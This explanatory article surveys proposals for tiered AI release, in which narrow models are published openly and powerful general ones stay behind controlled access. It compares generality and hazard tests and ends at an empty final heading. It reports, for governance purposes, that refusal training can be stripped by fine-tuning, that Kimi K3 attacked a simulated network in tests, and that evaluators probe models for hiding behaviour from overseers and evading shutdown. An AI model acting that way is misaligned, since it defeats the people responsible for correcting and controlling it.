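# Tiered openness for AI models: releasing narrow models openly and keeping general models behind controlled access

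## What it means to release a model openly, and why some want to tie release to capability

Tiered openness is a family of proposals in which the capabilities of an artificial intelligence (AI) model determine whether its developer may publish it for anyone to download. A specialised or weak model could be published this way, but the public could use a broad and powerful one only through a service that the developer controls.

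The dispute behind these proposals is fairly recent. Through most of the 2010s, researchers often published their models. In 2019 OpenAI withheld a text generator called GPT-2, citing concerns that included spam and offensive output, then released it nine months later. The analyst firm RedMonk, in *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, dates the shift towards closed models to this episode but attributes it at least as much to commerce as to safety, since a company can charge for what nobody else has. Of the 96 models RedMonk was tracking in 2026, about half were open in some way.

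### Weights, training and the word "open"

A modern AI model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. These strengths are numbers called the model's weights. In training, a computer runs examples through the network, compares the output with what it should have been, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, over billions or trillions of examples. For a leading model, this takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, put the cost of developing such a model from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. The trained weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model or change it.

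People usually change a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples to adjust its behavior or add a skill. A hospital could fine-tune a general model to read X-ray images better. Developers also use fine-tuning to teach a model to decline harmful requests, so its refusals come from a late stage of training that takes comparatively little computing power.

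Customers normally get more than the bare weights. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software, and such products often include filters that block harmful questions or answers. These filters run on the provider's computers and are not part of the weights, so someone who downloads the weights can run the model without them.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People often call such models "open source", but that term has a stricter meaning. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) quotes the Open Source Initiative's definition, which requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. Serious study requires the training code and a good description of the training data, which developers seldom release. None of the sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's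 *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes the data description that the definition requires. Licences can also fail to meet the definition. Meta, for example, published the weights of its Llama models under terms that restrict what others may do with them. There are exceptions, such as a Swiss public consortium that released the weights, data and training code of its national model.

In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), the computer scientist James Landay says that open weights settle only the question "Can I run this?", not whether anyone can trust the model or build the next one. This is a large gap for science, but it matters less in the dispute over misuse because the weights alone are enough for someone to use a model's abilities, for good or harmful purposes.

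### From internal use to full publication

The idea that openness is a range comes from *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), which sorts five years of releases into six options.

| Option | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement with selected samples | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Staged release | More access step by step, while the developer studies misuse | GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months |
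| Hosted access | Use of the model through an app or website | Midjourney |
| API access | Use of the model from inside their own software | GPT-3 at its launch |
| Downloadable | The weights | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | The weights, the training data and the code | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another. Staged release fits the list a little awkwardly because it is a timetable, while the other options are end states. Bengio and colleagues drop it from their version. They also distinguish APIs that only answer requests from those that let customers fine-tune the model, and they distinguish full publication with restrictions on use from full publication without them.

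Near the open end of the range, more outsiders can audit, repair and study a model, but the developer has less control over how people use it. Solaiman warns that near the closed end, a few rich companies decide how the technology develops and whose values it reflects. Access restrictions at intermediate positions can also fail. Stability AI planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, beginning with a hosted version, but the weights leaked twelve days later.

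Structured access is the standard term for the controlled middle of the range. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) defines it as a controlled interaction between a user and an AI system, which the developer builds by technical and often bureaucratic means. The aim is to prevent people from using the system harmfully, and from getting around that restriction by modifying or copying the system. Preventing harmful use calls for rules about who may use the model and for what, along with limits in the software. To keep users from modifying or copying the model, the provider mainly needs to keep the weights on its own servers. In practice, users log in, so the provider can identify them, monitor and limit what they do, and revoke their access.

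Shevlane's argument rests on the fact that a model is both information and a tool. People can use a tool without having the plans for it, and their access can be limited to certain uses. Publishing only part of the information is a poor substitute for this kind of control. Microsoft researchers released the chatbot DialoGPT without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its output was often offensive. Users could get no text from it without that code, but those who found a replacement online had the full chatbot. Shevlane concludes that no partial level of this kind of knowledge allows the beneficial uses while preventing the harmful ones.

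### What a developer gives up by publishing

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, divides the range of release options at the point where the weights become public. After that, the developer can no longer update filters, watch for misuse, cut off a customer or shut the model down. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous abilities, takes the same view in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It describes the loss of control as permanent because people can copy the weights, share them and run them on private, unmonitored machines.

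Websites that host models can take one down, and Bengio and colleagues consider this a real barrier to casual misuse. Takedowns do little to stop a determined person, who needs only one surviving copy. A company that finds a flaw in a model it offers through a controlled interface can fix it once for everyone, whereas the publisher of an open-weight model can only release a new version and hope that people switch. Users still find ways past the safeguards on a controlled interface, and thieves may steal the weights, but the operator can at least respond to misuse that comes through the interface.

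In 2026 the US Commerce Department used an export-control order to force Anthropic to take two hosted models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. The order could not have removed copies of openly released models from private hard disks. Landay notes that people who relied on the hosted models lost access because of a government's decision, and warns that access to closed AI may become a bargaining chip in trade disputes. AISI lists among the benefits of open weights that no provider can change or retire a model its users depend on. Both sides of the dispute recognize that an open release cannot be undone. This is dangerous if the model can do serious harm, but otherwise it guarantees users continued access.

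Refusals are an even weaker protection. AISI reports that people who have the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. This training mostly teaches a model when to refuse and leaves the underlying ability in place, so further fine-tuning can remove the refusals and keep the skill. Fine-tuning also costs little compared with the original training, which the developer has already paid for. Bengio and colleagues point out that many users have neither the skill nor the motive to do this, and that the concern is a small number of highly motivated people. Some developers now filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that there is less ability to recover. It is uncertain how well this holds up against real attackers.

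Open release has substantial benefits, and they reach people whom the large companies serve badly. A clinic or law firm that has the weights can run a model on its own machines without sending confidential data to anyone. A small team can adapt a model to a minority language without spending the hundreds of millions that training one from scratch would cost. Some safety research also needs the weights, including part of AISI's own.

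### Narrow, general-purpose and agent-capable models

A narrow model works well in one domain or on a small set of tasks. Mozilla gives the example of farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on the phone without a network connection. It is hard to see how anyone could do great damage with this model.

A general-purpose model is competent across a wide range of tasks, including many that nobody specifically trained it to do. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, for example, can translate, write code, draft legal documents and do mathematics. The boundary between narrow and general models is not always clear. Bengio and colleagues class AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules and cannot hold a conversation, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt it to many tasks in biology.

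An agent-capable model can use tools to carry out long, multi-step tasks with little supervision. A developer surrounds the model with software that lets it browse the web, run programs and keep notes, and the model then plans, acts, reads the result and tries again. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is one such model. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers had it attack a simulated company network. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven of ten.

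The simulated network had no active defenders, and the testers gave Kimi K3 a foothold inside it. The model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to attack the network. The testers concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended business systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it that initial access.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The newest estimate is that the best open-weight model is about three months behind closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale, to find the first day a publicly available closed model had matched the best open one. On 3 December 2026 the open-weight leader was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon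 Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368.

The figure depends on the date as well as the models. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and by this method it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. It has not shrunk steadily over the years either. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its launch in 2024.

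The gap is longer on most other measures. Epoch AI, a research institute, found an average lag of four months in early 2026 on an index that combines many tests. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put the open-weight DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. Two of CAISI's nine tests used questions that developers could not have trained on, which may explain part of the difference. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry placed the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the closed frontier in hacking skills. All these comparisons leave out models that companies had built but not yet released, so the true gap is probably larger.

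AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to repair their systems before similar abilities become available without safeguards. A few months is not long for a hospital or a water company to do this. The short lag also limits what any new rule could achieve. Models as capable as Kimi K3.1 Pro are already public and no government can recall them, so a line between open and closed models would apply only to later releases.

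Tiered openness is a compromise that sorts models by how much harm they could do at worst. Anyone may publish the weights of a model in the open tier, because the harm would be small even in the worst case. A model that could do great harm would belong to a closed tier, available only through structured access, so that someone can still correct or withdraw it.

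## The main proposals and how each assigns models to tiers

Since 2023, several groups have proposed ways to sort models into tiers. The proposals differ in what they measure and who decides, so a model that anyone could download under one might be available only through an interface under another.

### A grid of model types and release types

*PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, which first appeared in 2023, is one of the earliest schemes. Partnership on AI (PAI), a non-profit that brings together companies, universities and civil society groups, wrote it for developers of foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many uses. On PAI's website, a developer chooses one of three model types and one of four release types, and gets a list of recommended practices for that combination.

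Partnership on AI defines a specialised narrow model as one with tightly limited inputs, outputs and uses, such as a music generator. The next type, "advanced narrow and general purpose", includes chatbots and image generators, as well as narrow models with dangerous uses. A voice-cloning model does only one thing, but it belongs to this type because a fraudster could use it to impersonate someone. Some biological models are included for a similar reason. Frontier models, the highest type, go well beyond the current state of the art. A developer whose model falls between two types should choose the more capable type.

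The four release types are open access, which includes the weights; restricted access, through an API or hosted service; closed development, where only staff and a few outside testers use the model; and research release, for experimental models that need much more work before anyone could sell them.

Under Partnership on AI's guidance, developers can publish the weights of a specialised model if they accept fairly light duties. They should test the model for foreseeable misuse, describe how they built it and, where appropriate, include safety features that users cannot easily remove. For monitoring after release, the guidance suggests little more than reading what users report in public forums.

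Partnership on AI's checklist is longer for an open release of an advanced model. It asks developers to filter harmful material out of the training data, and suggests that before release they also fine-tune the model to behave as badly as possible, to learn what an attacker could get out of it. Because the original developer no longer controls the weights, Partnership on AI also assigns duties to the people who adapt the model, the websites that host it and the companies that build applications on it. It acknowledges weak points in this approach, including that licences forbidding harmful uses are hard to enforce and that some users may switch to a model with fewer conditions.

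Partnership on AI advises against starting with an open release for frontier models. Under its checklist for restricted access, developers should deploy the model in limited, experimental settings and study the effects before they consider full deployment. They should also verify users' identities, limit request rates, and decide in advance when they would restrict, suspend or retire the model.

A model counts as frontier if it clearly beats the current state of the art, so it can drop into the middle type a year later without losing any abilities. A model can also count as frontier if its developer lets it take real-world actions "through released interfaces or applications". A developer that published only the weights, without agent software, could argue that this criterion does not apply, although anyone who downloaded the weights could add the software.

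### Closed at first, perhaps open later

A model's tier can change over time. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argue that some models will be too risky to publish at first but may become safe to publish as society's defences improve.

Seger and colleagues define a highly capable model as one that performs well across a broad range of cognitive tasks, often as well as a human or better. They think such models need careful review, but they don't treat breadth alone as a reason to withhold one. They would withhold a model if it posed a significant threat and the risks of publishing it outweighed the benefits. They are mainly concerned with serious physical harm or disruption to the basic functions of society, for instance from a model that gave real help to someone building a biological weapon. They set no numerical threshold and did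 not claim that any model in 2023 was too dangerous to publish.

The risk assessment has to cover what other people could turn the model into, so testers need to be able to fine-tune it before release. If users could easily remove a safeguard, Seger and colleagues think it's better for the model not to have the dangerous ability at all. The first version of Stable Diffusion had a safety filter that was easy to switch off, so Stability AI removed inappropriate images from the training data for later versions instead.

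Seger and colleagues describe several ways to share a model that is too risky to publish:

- **Staged release.** The developer offers successively larger versions, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, but behind an API, and fixes problems before each new step. This also works as a test. If the developer has to add many safeguards between stages, publication would probably lead to misuse, because users could strip those safeguards out. The delay has a price, since competitors may take the market in the meantime.
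- **Gated download.** Vetted people or research groups receive the weights and run them on their own computers. They can study and fine-tune the model freely, but a single leak could make it public.
- **Research API.** The weights stay with the developer, and trusted researchers get more freedom to fine-tune the model than ordinary customers have.

Gated download falls between the open and closed tiers. The public cannot get the weights, but the developer has no reliable way to take back copies it has shared.

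Developers would make these decisions themselves at first. Seger and colleagues expect some would not adopt such standards voluntarily, so they want governments to use liability law, licensing or fines to enforce safety measures when the stakes are high enough.

### Counting autonomy, generality and intelligence

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, locates the greatest danger in a combination of three properties. Aguirre sets out what developers should still be free to build in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep The Future Human*. The institute's own version of the scheme, in Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), defines the properties as follows:

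- A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out tasks of many steps, or take complex actions in the real world, without much human oversight.
- It has strong generality if it has a wide range of uses, performs tasks that nobody specifically trained it for, and can learn new ones.
- It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A general model has to do this across a broad range of tasks.

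A system's tier is the number of these properties it has to a high degree, with an extra tier for very large amounts of computing.

| Tier | Systems | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Strong in none of the three | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Safety audits by national authorities |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Official approval of an assessment that puts the risk of major harm below a set level |
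| 3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | Formal proof that the system meets its requirements, including a kill switch that nobody can remove |
| 4 | Over 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train, or over 10²⁰ a second to run | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the limit | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the limit |

The Future of Life Institute puts AlphaFold in Tier 1 because it is neither general nor autonomous, even though it predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human. GPT-3 is also in Tier 1, because it could attempt almost any task but did most of them badly. OpenAI's o3 is in Tier 2 because it was both general and expert at its best tasks.

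Aguirre wants to prevent systems that are strong in all three properties, at least until people can guarantee control over them. Many systems below that level would be allowed as "tool AI", meaning AI that people can reliably control. Among the least worrying examples are a bidding program for auctions, a small language model and the Go-playing program AlphaGo. Systems that are strong in two of the properties would also be allowed, but managing them would take major effort.

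Counting properties has some weaknesses. Aguirre concedes that pushing hard on one property tends to raise the others, and that it may be difficult to build a very capable general model that nobody can easily make autonomous. Counting also treats all narrow expert systems alike, whatever their subject, though Aguirre would probably move an expert virology system up a tier even if it were narrow and passive.

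The tiers in *Keep The Future Human* determine whether a developer may train and deploy a system. They contain no separate rule for releasing weights, so permission to build tool AI is not in itself permission to publish its weights. Aguirre calls for strong restrictions on the public release of powerful systems, comparable to those on details of nuclear technology and explosives, because users can remove the safeguards. Open-weight models would get no exemption from the safety rules. Aguirre also doubts that open weights would do much to spread power, noting that Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate operating systems despite free alternatives.

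The scheme would not stop a developer from publishing a Tier 0 model. A Tier 3 developer would have to guarantee a kill switch that nobody could remove, and it is hard to see how anyone could do this for weights on a stranger's computer. For the tiers in between, whether a developer could publish would depend on how strictly national authorities judged the effects of publication. The scheme therefore resembles tiered openness, but it does not specify which models can be released openly and which need controlled access, as the other proposals try to do.

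### Openness in proportion to demonstrated safety

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, proposes allowing open release only if the developer can show that it is safe enough. The developer could do so with a safety case, a structured argument that sets out precise claims about a system's safety and the evidence for each.

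Most models would probably remain open to everyone. If a frontier model exceeded the safety threshold but had clear scientific value, credentialed researchers could download it through a verified-access programme. Özcan and colleagues take this idea from medicine, where archives such as UK Biobank give health data only to approved researchers who meet security standards. Other people could work with the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running experiments without receiving the weights.

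Some models might be too dangerous for any of these arrangements. Özcan and colleagues write, "If a model cannot be released safely, it must not be released at all," and accept that most of the world might then have no access to certain models. However, the quoted sentence concludes an argument about open weights, so it does not clearly rule out a hosted service with strong controls.

Özcan and colleagues leave the thresholds for government AI safety institutes to work out with specialists in each dangerous field, and they use two reports on biology to show why. The US National Academies concentrated on specialised biological design tools and found that these could not yet produce a pandemic pathogen on their own. RAND, a research organisation, looked mainly at large language models and warned that they were fast approaching expert performance in biology. Both concluded that an attacker would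 still need a lot of expertise, but their reports differed greatly in urgency. A single threshold for "biology" could easily miss one of these two kinds of model.

Developers currently decide for themselves which models to release openly. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, describes how OpenAI prepared its open-weight model gpt-oss for release in 2025. The company fine-tuned a copy to carry out malicious tasks, concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than those already available, and published it. Hundreds of versions without safeguards followed. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks, without presenting comparable tests. OpenAI's method is sensible, but its standard of comparison shifts with every competitor's release. If each new model only has to avoid being much more dangerous than the last, small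 increases in risk can add up to a large one.

### Taking the highest of four scores

The most formal scheme comes from Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. They start with the people who want access and name the three tiers after what those people want to do.

Tier 1, AI for Learning, is for students, teachers and the curious public. Its models are deliberately limited in ability, and anyone may download them anonymously. Tier 2, AI for Exploration, serves researchers, developers and businesses. Its weaker models may have open weights, while access to the stronger ones may require registration, proof of identity and a record of use. Tier 3 holds the most capable systems, whose weights the public cannot download. Vetted organisations can use these systems through a controlled service for work in fields such as defence, aviation and finance.

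A system's tier depends on four characteristics:

- **C, capability.** Regulators can estimate this from training compute, from scores on standard tests, and from tests of dangerous abilities such as helping with biological or cyber attacks. The tests of dangerous abilities should count most at the boundary between Tiers 2 and 3.
- **A, autonomy,** on a scale from 0 to 4. At level 0 the system only answers prompts. At level 1 it uses tools within a single turn, with a human confirming its actions. At level 2 it carries out plans of several steps and stops at checkpoints for human review. At level 3 it works for long periods with authority to act outside the conversation. At level 4 it can acquire resources, start further agents or change how it is deployed.
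- **D, domain consequence.** This reflects how much harm the system could do in the field it is built for or used in. Biological design and the control of critical infrastructure rank high.
- **S, usage and safety.** This combines the purpose that the developer declares with the evidence that the system is safe, including whether its safeguards survive an attempt to remove them by fine-tuning.

Each characteristic points to a tier, written T_C, T_A, T_D and T_S, and each of these is 1, 2 or 3. The system's overall tier, T, is the highest of them:

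T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

Suppose a company offers schools a tutoring model and declares that its purpose is education. The model's general ability is substantial but below the frontier, so T_C = 2. Teaching is not a high-consequence domain, so T_D = 1. The declared purpose and good safety results give T_S = 1. However, the model can also work for days without supervision, emailing parents, booking lessons and spending the school's money. This is autonomy level 3, which Toh and Jain say pushes a system towards Tier 3, so take T_A = 3. The result is:

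T = max(2, 3, 1, 1) = 3

The company could not publish the weights, and schools would have to use the model through a controlled service. Taking the maximum score prevents the three mild scores from hiding the serious one. Averaging all four would give 1.75, which rounds to Tier 2.

The label "educational" does not affect the result because it does not change what the model can do. A developer can easily declare a purpose, but the declaration does not bind a stranger who downloads the weights and uses the model for fraud. If a declaration could lower the tier, every developer would have a reason to call its model a teaching aid. Toh and Jain therefore let the declared purpose raise the tier but never lower it below what the other scores require. The same tutor would be at least Tier 3 if the company offered it for running a power grid.

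The company could seek a lower tier by removing the model's access to email and payments. This would work for a hosted product, but if the weights were public, anyone could reconnect the tools. The regulator would have to test what the model can do with tools attached, whether or not the company ships them. Only a model that couldn't work alone even with tools would get T_A = 1, and its tier would then be max(2, 1, 1, 1) = 2.

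A second formula limits how widely a developer may share the system:

X ≤ B(C, A, D, S)

X is the breadth of access that people actually get, from 0, where nobody has access, to 1, where anyone can download the weights anonymously. B is the maximum that the regulator permits for a system with those four characteristics. B never rises as capability, autonomy or domain consequence increases, and it never falls as demonstrated safety improves. It reaches zero at C_max, a level of capability beyond which Toh and Jain think nobody should build or deploy a system at all. If a regulator set B at 0.3 for the tutoring model, the company could not publish the weights, since that would make X equal to 1, but it could run a service for a limited group of schools. (The 0.3 is invented for the example.)

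Toh and Jain also show how a regulator could derive B from the amount of risk it is willing to accept:

B(C, A, D, S) = max{X : R(C, A, D, K(X, S)) ≤ R_max}

R is the expected harm, R_max is the highest R the regulator will tolerate, and K is the strength of the remaining controls, such as identity checks and the power to revoke access. Wider access lowers K, which raises R. B is the widest access that keeps R at or below R_max.

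These formulas give only the direction in which access should change, not the amount. Toh and Jain give no units for S, no values for B and no way to measure R, so two regulators could apply the scheme faithfully and reach different answers. S is particularly awkward because it combines a statement of purpose and test results in one variable.

Toh and Jain prefer to have an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, certify each system. They do not want developers to assign the tiers, since nobody would independently check the result, and they think legal thresholds carry more authority but are slow and coarse. An international standards body would publish the criteria, much as the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes internet protocols. Toh and Jain acknowledge that weights will leak and that some developers will publish their models regardless of the rules. They aim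 to make the spread of frontier models rarer and more expensive.

### Where the schemes disagree

A model that designs viruses at expert level, but does nothing else and does not act on its own, would be classified differently under almost every scheme. Partnership on AI would class it as an advanced model, which developers may publish if they take the recommended precautions. Seger and colleagues define highly capable models by their breadth, so it falls outside their main subject. By the Future of Life Institute's count, it belongs in Tier 1 alongside AlphaFold, though Aguirre would probably put it in a higher tier. Under Toh and Jain's rule, its domain score alone could put it in Tier 3.

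None of the schemes sorts models by breadth or autonomy alone. All are proposals or guidance with no legal force, though some are designed for governments to adopt.

| Scheme | What it sorts by | Who decides | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | Mixture: breadth and danger, with autonomy as one sign of a frontier model | The developer | Advice to developers and to those who adapt, host or build on their models |
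| Seger and colleagues | Danger, among broad models | The developer, with government oversight when the stakes are high | Advice to developers, standards bodies and governments |
| Aguirre and the Future of Life Institute | Mixture: autonomy, breadth and competence | National authorities | Proposal for binding rules |
| Özcan and colleagues | Danger, weighed against demonstrated safety | The developer, using standards from safety institutes | Advice to developers, safety institutes and governments |
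| Toh and Jain | Mixture: capability, autonomy, danger of the domain, and purpose | An independent certifying body | Proposal for regulators |

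## Sorting models by breadth or by danger

Most of these schemes combine two sorting rules that are easier to judge separately. Under a generality test, a model's tier depends on how broad its abilities are. Under a hazard test, it depends on whether the model could help someone cause specified serious harms, such as an epidemic or an attack on a power grid, regardless of its breadth. Both tests would restrict access to the strongest general-purpose models and let anyone download the cassava-leaf checker. But the generality test would release a specialised model that designs viruses and restrict a small chatbot that does many tasks poorly, while the hazard test would do the reverse.

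### Measuring breadth

The most direct way to measure a model's breadth is to give it a large and varied set of problems and count the kinds it handles competently. The result depends heavily on what the tester counts as one task. A single biological model might predict the shape of a protein, estimate the effect of a mutation and propose new designs. A biologist would probably count these as three tasks, while an outsider might count them as one. Bengio and colleagues count as the biologist would, which is why they class AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose.

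Another measure is transfer, or how well a model does on tasks that nobody trained it for. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) defines narrow AI partly this way, as AI that needs retraining before it can take on a new task. Transfer is close to what worries people about general models, since the abilities nobody trained for are the ones most likely to surprise a developer. Transfer is hard to measure in a model that has learned from much of the internet, because few tasks are clearly new to it. Low transfer is also a weak guarantee that a model will stay narrow once its weights are public, because anyone can then retrain it.

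A regulator could also sort models only by the type of output they produce. A weather model produces maps of temperature and pressure, which have few uses beyond forecasting, while a model that writes text can produce recipes, contracts, computer code and plans. This test takes almost no effort, but it is crude, because software that transcribes speech also produces text even though it is narrow.

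### The European Commission's working test

The European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". It does not specify how to measure either. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill the gap with a working test. The Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose if it meets two conditions:

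- Its developer used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations (FLOP) to train it.
- It can generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video.

Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data typically takes about 10²³ FLOP. The Commission singles out language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and it thinks no other type of output brings such a wide range of abilities. It concedes that training compute is an imperfect proxy for generality, but it chose this measure partly because many developers, including small ones, need a rule they can check easily.

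A model can meet both conditions and still be too narrow to count. The Commission illustrates this with imaginary models that each took 10²⁴ FLOP to train, ten times the threshold.

| What the model is built to do | Does it meet both conditions? | Is it general-purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribe speech | Yes, it generates text | No, if that is all it does well |
| Read text aloud | Yes, it generates speech | No, if that is all it does well |
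| Make songs from prompts and lyrics | Yes, because the songs contain words | No, if that is all it does well |
| Make sound effects, with some poor speech | Yes | No, if that is all it does well |
| Play chess or video games | No, wrong type of output | No |
| Model the weather | No, wrong type of output | No |

A model below the threshold can also count as general-purpose if it performs a wide range of tasks competently. The Commission judges difficult cases individually, based on the range of tasks the model can perform. The Commission's guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

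The Commission proposed a threshold of 10²² FLOP in its consultation and then raised it to 10²³, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. It explained that its examples below 10²³ FLOP were research models from academic groups and non-profits, which it did not consider representative of the models the Act should cover. This is a sensible reason to spare those groups some paperwork, but it is unrelated to how broad their models were. The threshold was still 10²³ FLOP in July 2026, after the EU had amended the Act, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

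The EU uses this definition to decide who must document their models and meet related duties, and a general-purpose model may still have open weights. If the same definition set the boundary of a closed tier, that tier would include many models. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites an Epoch AI count of at least 201 models above the threshold when the guidelines appeared, and another 126 that might be. Some of them were small. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the Commission's experts had studied eight reference models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters. Models of that size can run on an ordinary laptop.

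### Testing for danger

A hazard test starts with a list of harms, which usually includes biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. Evaluators look for different abilities depending on the harm.

For biology, the main question is how much a model adds to what people could do with an internet connection alone. Uplift studies compare how well volunteers do with and without the model. Laws and treaties limit what anyone can ask volunteers to make, so researchers often use harmless tasks that require similar skills, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Written tests are cheaper. Bengio and colleagues cite one in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology lab procedures. A high score shows that a model has the knowledge, but a novice would still have to obtain materials and carry out difficult lab work.

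Developers compare such results with their own thresholds. *BioTIER* (2026), which presents a test of how well models refuse dangerous biology requests, describes how two companies classed their models. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 could plausibly help people with basic technical training pursue known biological weapons. The model stayed below a higher threshold, which concerns help for experts and new kinds of weapons. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High" for biology and chemistry, and also for cybersecurity.

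In cybersecurity, evaluators test whether a model can find flaws in software, exploit them and link the steps into a complete attack, as in the 32-step test of Kimi K3. A poor result does not prove that a model is safe. Bengio and colleagues report that when outside testers gave some models better supporting software, the models showed greater hacking ability than pre-release tests had measured.

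Loss of control would mean that AI systems operated outside anyone's control and that regaining it was impossible or extremely difficult. Evaluators look for the abilities this would take, such as hiding behaviour from overseers, carrying out long plans and evading attempts to stop the system. Bengio and colleagues add two conditions. The system must tend to use these abilities harmfully, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity to do so. A developer that publishes a model's weights can promise little about either condition, because anyone who downloads the model can change its tendencies by fine-tuning and decide what to connect it to. Judgements about open release therefore have to depend mainly on the model's abilities.

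### Where the two tests disagree

The table shows where four real models would go if a regulator used only one of the tests.

| | Low hazard | High hazard |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | **Whisper**, OpenAI's speech-transcription model. Open under both tests. | **AlphaProteo**, Google DeepMind's protein-design model. Open under the generality test, closed under the hazard test. |
| **General** | **Llama 3.2 1B**, a small language model from Meta. Closed under the generality test, open under the hazard test. | **GPT-5.5**, OpenAI's general-purpose model. Closed under both tests. |

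Llama 3.2 1B has about a billion parameters, roughly the size the Commission had in mind when it set its threshold. It can summarise, translate and answer questions on almost any subject, though it often does so badly. A strict generality test would therefore put it behind an interface, but this would not improve safety because the model could not give an attacker expert help. Small clinics and language projects would lose a model they could run and adapt on their own machines.

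AlphaProteo proposes new proteins, which can be useful in medicine. Google DeepMind gives it only to selected researchers, and Bengio and colleagues cite it as an example of restricting a high-risk tool. AlphaProteo does not write essays or hold conversations, so it would probably count as narrow by the Commission's test. A regulator could exempt small chatbots by raising the compute threshold, but the higher threshold still wouldn't cover AlphaProteo and could exempt more models like it.

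### Why biology is the hard case

The best evidence on how many specialised biological models are dangerous comes from RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. They found 1,131 AI tools for biology and assessed 57 of the most advanced, rating each on its misusable abilities, maturity and availability (Zakaria, 2026, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*). RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gives the results: 13 tools were "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 were "Amber", meaning they need case-by-case review. The other 29 needed no immediate action.

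Eight of the 13 Red tools were fully open source. The share of Red tools among all 1,131 could be much lower than among the 57 assessed, because the researchers chose those 57 for being advanced. Availability also counted towards the score, which partly explains why so many of the Red tools were open. Even so, anyone can already download several of the tools that worried the assessors most.

A generality test based on language and computing power would miss many of these tools, which produce designs or predictions about molecules. Zakaria notes that teams can build many of them with modest computing power and public data. *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), says it is an open question how well computing power tracks the abilities and risks of biological tools. Their makers are also harder to oversee. A handful of companies build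 the leading language models, but the 57 tools in the index came from 24 countries. GovAI thinks self-regulation is less likely to work among so many research groups.

Biological models also need different safeguards from chatbots, which can be trained to refuse requests for help with a weapon. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), biological foundation models cannot recognize a user's intent or refuse a request. The same design request might come from a vaccine laboratory or from someone trying to evade a vaccine. Most of the protection therefore has to come from controlling who can use the model and what data developers train it on.

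The designs such models produce still often fail in the laboratory. Researchers have used a biological foundation model to generate a heavily modified virus, but it infects bacteria, not people. So far, the danger is mainly that such tools help people who already have considerable skill.

### How biology developers tier their own releases

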